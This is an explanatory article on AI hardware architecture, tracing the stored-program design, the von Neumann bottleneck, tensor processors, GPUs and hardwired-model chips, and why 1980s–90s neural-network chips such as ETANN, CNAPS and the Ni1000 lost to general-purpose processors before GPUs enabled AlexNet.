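# Hardware architecture and the trajectory of AI compute performance

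## What separates a stored-program computer from neural-network hardware?

Most artificial intelligence systems in use today are neural networks, which are large sets of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. A network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them. To run one, a computer multiplies the weights by other numbers and adds up the products. The computer's hardware architecture is the arrangement of its arithmetic circuits, its memory, the wiring between them and the circuits that determine which step comes next.

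Nearly every computer built since about 1950 follows the stored-program design. The machine keeps its instructions and data in memory and brings them to a processor, so engineers can change the program without changing the circuits. Neural-network hardware is more specialized. Engineers design its circuits for the arithmetic of neural networks and, in the extreme case, for a single trained model. The degree of specialization affects how fast a chip runs a network, how much energy it uses, what it costs and how far its makers can scale it up. It also matters to forecasters, who usually extrapolate from past trends in computing power and have to judge whether a new dominant kind of hardware would change those trends.

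### The stored-program design

*Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, a 1946 report by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann to the US Army Ordnance Department, gave an early and detailed account of the stored-program computer. Their machine had a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control unit, and devices for input and output. They proposed to code each instruction as a number, so that one memory could hold both instructions and data. The control unit carries out instructions in the order they are stored, unless one makes it jump to another place in memory. A conditional jump depends on the sign of a number, so a program can repeat a sequence of instructions until a result meets some condition.

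Engineers often call a stored-program computer a von Neumann machine. The name gives von Neumann too much credit, because J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly at the University of Pennsylvania had worked out much of the idea before he wrote about it.

In the 1946 report, Burks and colleagues also wrote that a special-purpose machine has its instructions built into its design, while a general-purpose machine must have somewhere to store them. They treated the degree of specialization as a compromise between speed and cost. For example, a machine without a multiplier, which multiplies by repeated addition, is cheaper but slower.

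### One neuron, followed through the machine

The basic unit of a neural network is the artificial neuron. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, define it as a nonlinear function, such as max(0, value), of a weighted sum of the inputs. With three inputs x and three weights w, the neuron computes:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

Take inputs of 1, 2 and 3 and weights of 4, 5 and 6, the numbers that Backus (1982), in *Function-level computing*, used for a worked example. A plain stored-program machine could handle them like this:

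1. Fetch an instruction and set a running sum to 0.
2. Fetch an instruction and load the input 1 from memory.
3. Fetch an instruction and load the weight 4 from memory.
4. Fetch an instruction and multiply, which gives 4.
5. Fetch an instruction and add the product to the sum, which is now 4.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the input 2 and the weight 5, which brings the sum to 14, and for the input 3 and the weight 6, which brings it to 32.
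7. Fetch an instruction and keep the larger of 0 and the sum, which is 32.
8. Fetch an instruction and store 32 in memory.

That comes to 15 instructions and 7 pieces of data. If each takes one word of memory, 22 words pass between memory and processor to do three multiplications and three additions. A loop would shorten the program, but the machine would still run the instructions on every pass, along with extra ones to count the passes and jump back.

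John Backus, who led the creation of the programming language Fortran at IBM, named this problem in his 1977 Turing Award lecture. He called the connection between processor and memory the von Neumann bottleneck because the contents of a huge memory have to pass through it one word at a time. In a passage of the lecture reproduced in the forum post *Merging Computer Processing and Memory to Speed Artificial Intelligence Training*, Backus pointed out that much of this traffic concerns where to find data rather than the useful data itself.

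Designers have since widened the connection and added caches, small fast memories on the processor chip that hold recently used instructions and data. An article in Communications of the ACM distinguishes a bottleneck for instructions from one for the numbers they operate on. Caches help greatly with instructions, since a loop uses the same few repeatedly. They help much less with the weights of a large network. To produce one piece of text, a language model uses each weight once, and by the time the processor returns to the first weights, the cache has overwritten them. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the weights of Llama 3 8B, a small language model, at 16 gigabytes when each weight takes 16 bits. The Intel server processor that Jouppi and colleagues used for comparison had about 50 megabytes of memory on the chip. Almost every weight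 therefore has to cross the connection on every pass.

Backus's remedy was a new style of programming, built from functions that act on whole lists of numbers. He hoped that new machines would follow, and described a design by Gyula Magó at the University of North Carolina with as many as a million small cells. Each cell would contain a processor and a little memory, and a tree of connections would add up the results. *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (June 1978), a set of notes filed under the initials of the computer scientist John McCarthy, doubts that the programming style solves the bottleneck by itself. It argues that parallelism solves it, and that programmers can express parallelism in the older notation too. AI chips have largely confirmed this, because they gain their speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once, mostly under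 conventional programs.

### A layer is a matrix times a vector

A layer of a network is a group of neurons that, in the simplest case, all receive the same inputs. If the weights of each neuron form one row of a table, the table is a matrix W, the list of inputs is a vector x, and the layer computes:

y = f(Wx)

Here f applies the nonlinear function to each sum. A layer of m neurons with n inputs each takes m × n multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Engineers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons has about 16.8 million weights and takes about 33.6 million operations. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the weights fill about 33.6 megabytes, so the chip performs one operation for each byte of weights it fetches. Engineers call this ratio of operations to bytes arithmetic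 intensity.

Neural-network computation is unusually regular. The multiplications have no data dependencies, according to *Hardware and Software Optimizations for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* (2020), so a chip can do them in parallel. A compiler can also plan the whole schedule before any data arrive, including which weight is multiplied by which input and where the result goes. A word processor can't be scheduled this way because its next step depends on what the user types, and CPU designers devote a lot of circuitry to handling that unpredictability. Google left most of this circuitry out of its first AI chip. Jouppi and colleagues report that control took up just 2% of the chip's area.

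The regularity has limits. A layer has to wait for the results of the layer before it. Some models also route each piece of text to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Patel and Singh note that this produces irregular memory access that general-purpose hardware handles poorly.

### Training and inference

Training sets the weights, and inference uses the finished model. In training, a computer runs examples forward through the network, measures the error, works backward through the layers to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights. Training hardware therefore has to write weights as well as read them. A manufacturer can build weights permanently into a chip only because inference normally doesn't change them.

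A language model runs inference in two phases. It reads the prompt during prefill, then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time during decode. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, explains the difference in terms of matrices. Prefill handles many tokens together and multiplies a matrix by a matrix, so the chip uses each weight many times after fetching it. Training also multiplies matrices by matrices. Decode multiplies a matrix by a single vector, so the chip must fetch every weight to produce one token. Operators recover some of the weight reuse by decoding for many users at once. The model also stores a record of earlier tokens in the key-value cache, which it rereads at each step.

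### Four design choices

For a buyer, the most important difference is how easily the program can be changed. A CPU, or central processing unit, runs any software, while the HC1, a chip from the company Taalas, has the weights of one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, built in. Running a new model requires a new chip, which Taalas expects to produce in about two months, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a rival design. In the meantime, small add-on sets of weights allow limited adjustment. For a much larger model, *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that a straightforward hardwired design would require more than 200 sets of photomasks, the stencils used to make chips, at a cost of about $6 billion. The paper proposes a denser way of embedding weights to reduce that cost.

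Where a neural network's weights are stored determines how far they travel, and moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. DRAM is dense, relatively slow memory on separate chips. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, stacks DRAM right beside the processor. SRAM is fast memory on the processor chip itself, but it takes up much more area per bit. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX system has 256 chips in a rack, each with 500 megabytes of SRAM, and a model with 31 billion weights occupies at least 64 of those chips. Taalas uses read-only memory, whose contents are set during manufacturing. In-memory computing performs the arithmetic in the memory array where the weights are stored.

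Chips also differ in how they represent numbers. A digital chip uses bits, while an analogue chip uses a continuous physical quantity. IBM Research stores weights in the physical state of phase-change memory, which keeps its state without power, and uses the memory circuit to multiply and add in place. An input voltage across a cell drives a current proportional to voltage times conductance, and currents that meet on one wire add up. The result is a weighted sum, though it is less exact than one computed by digital circuits.

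The last design choice is timing. Most chips advance on the ticks of a clock. A neuromorphic chip, which engineers model on nervous systems, sends a signal only when an event occurs, such as a unit reaching its threshold. Event-driven operation does not require analogue circuits. IBM's TrueNorth, for example, sends digital spikes between artificial neurons.

The table classifies seven kinds of chip by these choices. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a programmable chip with thousands of parallel arithmetic units, and is now the main processor for AI. A tensor processor is a programmable chip built around large matrix-multiplication units. The entries describe typical designs, and individual chips depart from them.

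| Kind of chip | Program | Where the weights sit | Signals | Timing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Any software | DRAM, with some copies in cache | Digital | Clock | Intel Haswell |
| GPU | Any software, best if highly parallel | DRAM or HBM | Digital | Clock | Nvidia Blackwell |
| Tensor processor | Software made of matrix instructions | DRAM or HBM, then the multiplier array | Digital | Clock | Google TPU |
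| On-chip-memory chip | Loadable software and weights | SRAM on the chip | Digital | Clock | Groq 3 LPX |
| In-memory chip | Largely fixed arithmetic, rewritable weights | The memory cells that do the multiplying | Often analogue | Usually a clock | IBM phase-change chip |
| Neuromorphic chip | Configurable network of neurons | Memory beside each unit | Digital or analogue | Events | IBM TrueNorth |
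| Hardwired-model chip | One model, fixed at manufacture | Read-only memory on the chip | Digital | Clock | Taalas HC1 |

### A difference of degree

GPUs and tensor processors still run stored programs. *TPU architecture*, Google Cloud's customer documentation, describes the GPU as "still a general-purpose processor" whose arithmetic units read numbers from registers or shared memory on the chip for every calculation and write the result back. A GPU does thousands of these calculations at once, which raises throughput but doesn't eliminate the reads and writes.

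A tensor processor cuts memory traffic further. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes designs in which arithmetic units form a chain and pass data directly to one another. Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) arranges such chains in a grid called a systolic array. The neuron from the earlier example would occupy one column, with the weights 4, 5 and 6 already stored in three multipliers. The top multiplier receives the input 1, computes 4 and passes it down. The middle one multiplies 2 by 5, adds the 4 and passes down 14. The bottom one multiplies 3 by 6, adds the 14 and outputs 32. No intermediate sum returns to memory, and the next set of inputs can follow one clock cycle later, using the same weights.

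The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, but it still kept its weights in 8 gigabytes of off-chip DRAM and carried out about a dozen kinds of instruction. In one respect it was less of a stored-program computer than a GPU, because it did not fetch its own instructions. The program was still stored in memory, but in that of the host server, which sent the instructions to the chip. Current TPUs have a scalar unit that handles control flow and calculates memory addresses, much as the control unit of 1946 did.

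Even the hardwired chip keeps some ordinary memory, because the key-value cache changes with every token. *Ankhdjet* (2026), a paper on a similar design, notes that the cache must stay in writable memory on the chip.

Statements about the end of the von Neumann machine tend to obscure these gradations. The article in Communications of the ACM predicted that the machine's dominance would begin to fade by 2020, benefiting brain-like chips among others. Computing did shift away from the CPU, but mostly toward other chips that run stored programs, such as GPUs. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of revenue from AI accelerators, the industry's name for chips that speed up neural networks.

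### How engineers measure these chips

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of numbers with a movable decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. A chip's peak rate follows from its design. The first TPU had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units and a clock of 700 million cycles per second. Each unit could do two operations per cycle, so the peak was about 92 trillion operations per second. Real programs run below the peak because the units often wait for data.

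Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, or FLOP/J. One watt is one joule per second, so dividing operations per second by watts gives the same number. By Google's figures for hardware it deployed in 2015, the TPU performs about 1.2 trillion operations per joule at its rated 75 watts. One processor of an Nvidia K80 card, with a peak of 2.8 trillion FLOP/s at 150 watts, performs about 0.02 trillion.

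That comparison favors the TPU because the two chips worked at different precision, the number of bits used to store each number. The TPU used 8-bit integers, and the K80 used floating-point numbers. Jouppi and colleagues cite an estimate that an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one. Engineers convert trained weights to fewer bits through quantization, usually with some loss of accuracy. Nvidia's GPUs have moved to lower precision too. Peake lists 16-bit arithmetic on the Pascal generation of 2016, 8-bit floating point on Hopper in 2022 and 4-bit on Blackwell in 2024. The K80 figure in the comparison also covers only one of the card's two processors, with the speed boost off. The peak for both with the boost on was 8.7 trillion.

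Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and the arithmetic units. On this measure the order reverses, with the K80 processor at 160 gigabytes per second and the TPU at 34. Performance per dollar is peak operations per second divided by the price of the chip. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a price of $25,000, to take round numbers, offers 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. This measure excludes the cost of electricity, networking and the building that houses the chip.

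Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Architecture is how designers use those transistors. FLOP/s can rise because chips have more transistors, because their architecture has changed, or because they use fewer bits per number.

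## Why did the neural-network machines of the 1950s to 1990s lose to general-purpose computers?

Engineers began building neural-network hardware in the 1950s. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University invented the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples. According to the Computer History Museum, he built devices that could recognize simple numbers and letters. His best-known machine, the Mark I, viewed an image through a 20-by-20 grid of photocells. Its weights were variable resistors, and electric motors turned them during training. Rosenblatt had already run the perceptron as a program on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer, so neural-network hardware had a competitor from the start.

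Interest in neural networks fell after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what simple perceptrons can't compute. It revived in the 1980s, largely because of backpropagation, a way of training networks by working backward from the error. In their 1989 review, *Digital Systems for Artificial Neural Networks*, Atlas and Suzuki point out that the revival coincided with cheap, widely available computers. Any researcher with access to one could run experiments with millions of multiplications and additions, but some soon wanted more speed than these computers offered.

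### What the DARPA panel expected

In 1987 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) commissioned a national review of the field. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) reports the results as of February 1988. The panelists measured speed in connections per second, where one connection is one multiply-accumulate. They put an IBM PC/AT at 25,000, a Sun 3 workstation at 250,000 and a Cray supercomputer at 50 million. They estimated that a fly's nervous system performs about a billion.

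The panelists expected single chips to approach a trillion connections per second within a few years, and thought engineers could link thousands of chips to store between 100 million and a billion weights. They also looked to gallium arsenide, a faster semiconductor than silicon, and to optical devices. They warned that without better hardware, the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness."

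The panelists' survey of applications gave less reason for urgency. Of the 77 applications researchers described to them, only four were in regular use, and all four ran on personal computers without special neural hardware. One was a speech recognizer with a 100-word vocabulary. The applications they plotted by size and speed needed far less than existing simulators could offer. The panelists blamed the small number of products on a lack of research funding, but it may also be that few people yet had a problem that needed a faster neural network.

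### The machines of 1988 to 1995

*Special-Purpose Digital Hardware for Neural Networks*, a survey by Ienne, Cornu and Kuhn, groups designs by whether they used standard digital parts or custom processors. The first commercial "neurocomputers" were mostly add-on boards made from standard parts. Atlas and Suzuki list training speeds of 5 million connections per second for TRW's Mark IV, 2 million for a board from Science Applications International Corporation and 1.8 million for one from Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputers. The fastest working machine in their comparison, at 17 million, was Warp, a programmable parallel computer that researchers also used for many other tasks.

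Custom chips were much faster than general-purpose computers. Intel announced the ETANN, or Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network, in 1989. It had 64 analogue neurons and 10,240 weights, stored as electric charge in memory cells that keep their contents without power. Around 1990, Mark Holler, one of its engineers, compared it with eight other designs in *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems*, which gives its speed as 2 billion connections per second at a precision of 6 bits. Analogue circuits vary from chip to chip, but training on the chip itself could adjust the weights to compensate.

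Adaptive Solutions, a company in Oregon, took a more flexible approach with CNAPS. Its founder, Dan Hammerstrom, describes the design in the Office of Naval Research's *Science to Applications* (1995), a collection of articles on neural-network products. Each chip used 64 small digital processors that all carried out the same instruction on different data, and each processor had 4 kilobytes of memory for weights. To compute a layer, the system broadcast one input at a time, and each processor multiplied it by its own weight and added the product to a running sum. At 25 million cycles per second, a chip could perform 1.6 billion of these multiply-and-add steps, or connections, per second. Adaptive Solutions put 80 processors on each chip and used any 64 that worked, which reduced the cost of manufacturing defects.

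Siemens had a prototype of SYNAPSE-1 running by autumn 1992. It used eight custom chips with 16 multipliers each, in a systolic arrangement like that of the later Google TPU. It multiplied 16-bit integers, kept 48-bit sums, and reached about 5 billion connections per second. Unlike ETANN and CNAPS, it stored its weights in ordinary DRAM, so the prototype had room for 128 megabytes of them.

MANTRA I, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, was also systolic. According to Reetuparna Das's article for SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, it had an array of up to 40 by 40 processors, each handling numbers one bit at a time. Such processors are small and can trade precision for speed, since shorter numbers take fewer cycles.

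The Ni1000, which Intel and Nestor developed with funding from the Navy and DARPA (then ARPA), instead stored up to 1,024 example patterns and measured how far a new input was from each. The chip had 512 units for calculating these distances and represented each feature of a pattern in 5 bits. Its makers claimed that it performed 16.5 billion operations per second at 33 million cycles per second and drew 3 watts. An editor's note in the Navy collection put the speed at 25 billion operations per second, without explaining the difference.

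The makers' peak figures for the four machines are below. The Ni1000 figure counts simple integer operations, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

| Machine | Arithmetic | Precision | Claimed peak speed | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETANN, one chip | Analogue | 6 bits | 2 billion connections/s | 10,240 weights |
| CNAPS, one chip | Digital | 8 or 16 bits | 1.6 billion connections/s | 256 kilobytes |
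| SYNAPSE-1, eight chips | Digital | 16 bits | 5 billion connections/s | 128 megabytes |
| Ni1000, one chip | Digital | 5 bits | 16.5 billion operations/s | 1,024 patterns |

None of these came close to the trillion connections per second that the DARPA panelists had expected. The fastest chip in Holler's comparison, from AT&T, reached 80 billion, but only with single-bit inputs. Still, all of them were much faster than the personal computers and workstations of their day.

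### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a special-purpose chip is A times as fast as a general-purpose rival, and the rival's speed grows by a fraction g each year. After t years the rival is (1 + g)ᵗ times as fast as it was. If nobody improves the special chip, its lead ends when (1 + g)ᵗ = A. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

t = ln A / ln(1 + g)

In their textbook on computer architecture, John Hennessy and David Patterson put the growth of processor performance at about 52% a year from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s. At that rate, a tenfold lead lasts ln(10) / ln(1.52), or 5.5 years, and a hundredfold lead lasts only twice as long, 11 years.

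Development time uses up part of the lead. If designers aim for ten times the speed of today's PC and need three years to finish the chip, PCs will be 3.5 times as fast by the time it goes on sale. The chip's remaining 2.8-fold lead lasts another two and a half years.

A company can extend its special chip's lead by releasing new versions. If the chip improves at a rate h each year, the denominator becomes ln((1 + g) / (1 + h)). With h at 20%, a tenfold lead lasts 9.7 years instead of 5.5, and if h equals g it never ends. Neural chips were made of the same kinds of transistors as ordinary processors, so their makers could in principle have kept pace, but they needed enough sales to pay for each redesign.

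The value of A is also easy to overstate, because a chip speeds up only part of a job. Hammerstrom used Amdahl's law to make this point. If the chip handles a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

A chip that speeds up 80% of a job 20-fold makes the whole job 4.2 times as fast. A chip that speeds up 20% of it 1,000-fold makes the whole job only 1.25 times as fast. A buyer choosing between such a chip and waiting for a faster PC should therefore compare the speed of whole systems, and PCs close a 4.2-fold gap in just 3.4 years.

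Hammerstrom calculated that Adaptive Solutions' CNAPS chip would run one small network about 600 times as fast as a workstation. But when the company sold the chip on a card for speeding up image editing in Adobe Photoshop, he reported that it was generally 3 to 10 times as fast as a Power Mac. General-purpose processors were improving by 52% a year, fast enough to close a lead of that size in two and a half to five and a half years.

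### The case of the Ni1000

The erosion of its speed advantage probably doesn't fully explain why the Ni1000 lost, since PCs did not catch up with it quickly. In 1995, Michael Glier and Mark Laird of Nestor and Leon Cooper of Brown University estimated that a conventional computer would have to run over 65 billion instructions per second to come close to the Ni1000's speed, or about four instructions for each of the chip's operations.

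By the rough measure of peak instruction rates, PC processors caught up around 2010, some 15 years after the claim, although growth in single-core speed had slowed since about 2005. Intel's first Core i7, released in late 2008, had four cores running at up to 3.2 billion cycles per second. At four instructions per core per cycle, it peaked at about 51 billion instructions per second. A six-core model from 2010 ran at 3.3 billion cycles per second and peaked at about 80 billion instructions per second.

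A comparison of character-recognition speeds leads to a similar estimate. According to the Navy collection, a scanner with a fast Intel 486 processor could recognize about 30 handwritten characters per second. The collection's editors expected the Ni1000 to recognize 5,000 to 10,000. By the formula, that lead of roughly 170 to 330 times would last 12 to 14 years. The true lead was probably smaller, because the Ni1000 figure was a forecast and Intel had already replaced the 486 with the Pentium as its leading PC processor.

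Both estimates also assume that the PC handles one number per instruction. In 1997 Intel added instructions that can act on eight 8-bit numbers at once. In the best case, these cut the instruction count by a factor of eight, which takes five years off the chip's lead. That still leaves roughly seven to ten years for the chip to find customers, so the loss of its speed advantage can't by itself explain why so few people bought it.

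### Speed that few customers needed

A better explanation is that customers' tasks needed far less speed than the chip offered. One manufacturer used the Ni1000 in a machine that read postal codes from envelopes, processing up to 50,000 pieces of mail per hour, or about 14 per second. A Canadian postal code has six characters, so the machine had to recognize about 83 characters per second. The chip could in theory classify 143,000 per second on this task, around 1,700 times as many, but its board couldn't supply data that fast.

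The 486 scanner read 30 characters per second, and processing mail required less than three times that speed. PCs were improving at 52% a year, fast enough to close the gap in two and a half years. The comparison is rough, because the 486 read handwriting and the mail machine read printed addresses. Even so, most of the Ni1000's speed was unnecessary for this task.

Holler identified the same imbalance in other chips. He divided each chip's connections per second by its number of weights, which gives the number of times it could run through its whole network in a second. ETANN's figure was about 195,000. He estimated that biological systems run at about 100, and argued that this rate was about right for speech, vision and handwriting, which people process in about a second. A network of ETANN's size would need only a million connections per second to run 100 times a second, and the Sun 3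 in the DARPA comparison already reached a quarter of that speed.

Holler doubted that chips like ETANN would make neural hardware a big business any time soon. He thought that speech and vision needed machines with about 10 million weights and a billion connections per second. ETANN was fast enough, but it had only a thousandth of that many weights.

CNAPS had more memory, but training used it up quickly. Each connection needed two bytes for the weight, two to accumulate changes to it and two for a second copy of the weight, used in the backward pass. With space set aside for a lookup table, a chip could train about 41,000 weights, and the largest system, with eight chips, could train about 330,000. A vision network in the DARPA study had 17 million connections and fitted in the memory of a VAX, a general-purpose minicomputer, though it ran slowly.

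Some users did need the speed, but there weren't many of them. Four CNAPS chips could train a network almost a thousand times as fast as a Sparc2 workstation. R2 Technology used CNAPS to scan mammograms. Sharp and Mitsubishi built prototypes that read printed Japanese at several hundred characters per second, compared with 10 to 50 for commercial systems, but neither system was on sale yet in 1995.

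### Precision, algorithms and software

Low precision mattered less than it might seem, at least for digital chips. Adaptive Solutions simulated its target applications before choosing a design and found that 8 or 16 bits were enough. Its standard version of backpropagation used 16-bit weights and handled every classification problem the company tried. For the few curve-fitting problems that needed more precision, a 32-bit version matched floating-point arithmetic in every case the company had studied.

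Analogue chips faced greater difficulties. In his introduction to Atlas and Suzuki's review, the engineer Robert Marks wrote that only digital hardware was accurate enough for backpropagation, though this was too strong as a general rule because Intel did train networks on ETANN. Analogue circuits also have to work across a range of temperatures and voltages, which Hammerstrom considered a major reason why few left the laboratory. Digital chips such as CNAPS persuaded researchers at the Naval Air Warfare Center in California to give up their belief, held from 1986 to 1991, that only analogue hardware could fit enough computing into a missile.

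Fixed algorithms were a more serious problem. Hammerstrom warned that building an algorithm into a chip makes sense only if the algorithm is stable, and neural-network methods were still changing. Atlas and Suzuki had a similar concern about the fastest digital designs. The Ni1000 shows the risk. Its circuits measured distances to stored patterns, and neither of its two built-in training methods was a form of backpropagation. Yet Hammerstrom cites an estimate that more than 90% of neural-network applications used backpropagation or a variant.

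CNAPS and SYNAPSE-1 were both programmable, but they had less software than an ordinary computer and were harder to program well. Adaptive Solutions supplied a version of C for CNAPS in which programmers had to spread their data across the processors. Siemens let users build networks from ready-made parts, but getting the best performance from SYNAPSE-1 required knowledge of its processors and memory. Code tuned for a neural machine was useful only as long as its maker stayed in business, while a PC program could move to next year's faster model with little or no change.

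The small market made all these problems worse. Intel could spread the cost of designing a PC processor over millions of sales, while the makers of neural chips had few buyers to pay for new versions, compilers and support. Some weren't sure who the buyers would be. The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip* recounts that when the columnist visited the ETANN team, someone told him that "nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." Adaptive Solutions looked for customers in image editing, which suggests that neural networks alone didn't attract enough.

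The erosion formula still helps explain the outcome, because it shows how quickly a company had to find customers. A programmable chip with a useful lead of three to ten times had only a few years before PCs caught up. If the chip had sold well, its maker could have paid for a successor and kept the lead. The Ni1000 had longer, but it suited fewer tasks, and many of those soon ran well enough on a PC.

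### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave a broader account of such failures in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image. But they lacked affordable hardware that could do thousands of multiplications at once. Specialized chips were a poor investment because general-purpose processors improved so quickly. Slow experiments also made neural networks look less promising than they were.

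The record of the 1990s supports much of this argument, especially the part about investment, but suitable hardware did exist. A laboratory with a CNAPS system could train small networks far faster than its competitors, and it should have made much more progress than they did if speed had been the only constraint. But such laboratories still had little memory for weights, immature software and few large labelled training sets. General-purpose computers had also helped the field survive, since the revival of the 1980s took place mostly on them.

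Hooker's argument is also hard to test because nobody can rerun the history with different hardware. When an idea fails, it is hard to tell whether the machines of its time didn't suit it or whether it just wasn't very good. The argument is easiest to apply to neural networks because they later succeeded on other hardware. For an idea that hasn't yet succeeded, it gives a reason to try different machines, but no way to know beforehand whether they would help.

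## How did GPUs and tensor processors overtake the CPU?

The neural chips of the 1990s had few customers and competed with general-purpose processors (CPUs) that became 52% faster every year. By 2012, CPUs were improving slowly, a slowdown that began with a limit on heat. Researchers had also found neural networks that needed far more speed than CPUs offered.

### The end of Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. Their rule, known as Dennard scaling, explains why chips could get faster for about three decades without running much hotter. It follows from the formula for the power a circuit uses in switching, which Hennessy (2020) gives in a set of lecture slides:

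P = f × C × V²

Here f is the clock frequency, V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge the circuit moves at a given voltage. If a new generation of transistors is smaller by a factor of 1.4 in each direction, capacitance and voltage both fall by the same factor, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The power per transistor is then 1.4 × (1/1.4) × (1/1.4)², or about half what it was. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so the same piece of silicon holds twice as many, running 1.4 times as fast, for the same total power.

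Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak some current even when they are off, and they leak much more if designers lower the voltage at which they switch. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales as before, the power per transistor doesn't fall, and a chip with twice as many transistors draws twice the power. Even if the clock speed also stays fixed, power per unit of area rises by 40%.

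*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2004 or 2005. The change was gradual, and some of the benefit lasted until about 2012. Horowitz (2014) argues that power limited computing even before the scaling broke down.

Clock speeds rose from 25 million cycles per second in 1985 to 3 billion in 2002. At that pace they would have reached about 270 billion by 2018, according to a presentation by Thompson (2020). But the 2018 chip he shows has six cores running at 4 billion cycles per second.

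Extra cores were the industry's main substitute for a faster clock, but they help only with work that a program can divide. By Amdahl's law, if 1% of a job has to run on one core, 64 cores finish the whole job only 39 times as fast as one core would. In many everyday programs, the share that can't be divided is much larger than 1%.

*A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2018) reported that single-core performance had improved by only 3% in the previous year. The table combines this figure with Thompson's growth rates for earlier periods and shows how long a special-purpose chip's tenfold lead would last at each rate if nobody improved the chip.

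| Period | Yearly gain in processor performance | Life of a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2003 | 52% | 5.5 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 11 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 20 years |
| 2015–2018 | 4% | 59 years |
| Latest year, as of June 2018 | 3% | 78 years |

The 78-year figure does not apply literally to neural networks. Their arithmetic divides easily among cores, so CPUs kept getting faster at this work through more cores and wider vector instructions, which act on many numbers at once. Specialized chips also have to compete with one another. But a company that spent three years designing one no longer had to expect ordinary processors to erase most of its lead before the first sale.

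### How a GPU spends its transistors

A CPU core uses much of its circuitry to run one sequence of instructions quickly. A core that starts four instructions per clock cycle and takes 15 cycles to finish each one can have 60 in progress. About 15 of those will be branches, where the program may continue in either of two ways. The core guesses which way each branch will go and starts work on that path. To guess all 15 correctly 90% of the time, it must guess each one correctly 99.3% of the time. On one Intel Core i7, wrong guesses wasted an average of 19% of the instructions in a set of standard test programs.

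This control work also takes energy. Handling one instruction in such a core uses 20 to 40 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers uses about 1.1 picojoules.

A GPU shares its control circuitry among many calculations. In Nvidia's design, a group of 32 threads, or small streams of work, runs the same instruction on different data. When a group has to wait for memory, the GPU switches to another instead of guessing which instructions will come next. Peake describes a chip with just enough scheduling circuitry to keep thousands of threads going. The principle was not new, since CNAPS had already used one instruction to control 64 processors.

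According to Thompson and Spanuth, a typical GPU's clock runs at about a third of the speed of a typical CPU's, but the GPU does about 100 times as many calculations per cycle, or roughly 33 times as many per second. It can move 5 to 10 times as much data per second to and from memory, but each request takes longer. A GPU is therefore slower than a CPU at work that is unpredictable or hard to divide. Nvidia claimed in 2017 that a GPU was at least 35 times as fast as a CPU for the image-recognition network AlexNet.

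GPUs also had the large market that neural chips had lacked. Video games repeat the same few calculations for millions of pixels, and gamers paid for one generation of GPUs after another. In 2006 Nvidia introduced the first GPU that supported CUDA, its system for writing general-purpose programs for graphics chips. Researchers could then run neural networks on a mass-market product without needing custom chips.

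### Why two gaming cards were enough for AlexNet

*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) traces the current wave of AI to AlexNet. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs had to identify the objects in photographs. AlexNet had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The team trained it in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards.

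A rough count of the arithmetic shows why two cards were enough. AlexNet takes about 0.7 billion multiply-accumulates, or 1.4 billion operations, to classify an image. Training on an image takes about three times as many, because the backward pass costs roughly twice as much as the forward pass. The team went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, so the total was:

1.2 million × 90 × 4.3 billion ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

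Each card had a peak of about 1.6 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the two together would have finished in 1.7 days, so the actual training time implies that they ran at roughly 30% of their peak. A good four-core desktop CPU of 2011 had a peak of about 0.22 trillion operations per second and, also running at 30%, would have needed about 11 weeks. A researcher could have waited that long for one result, but not for each of the many versions trained while developing a network.

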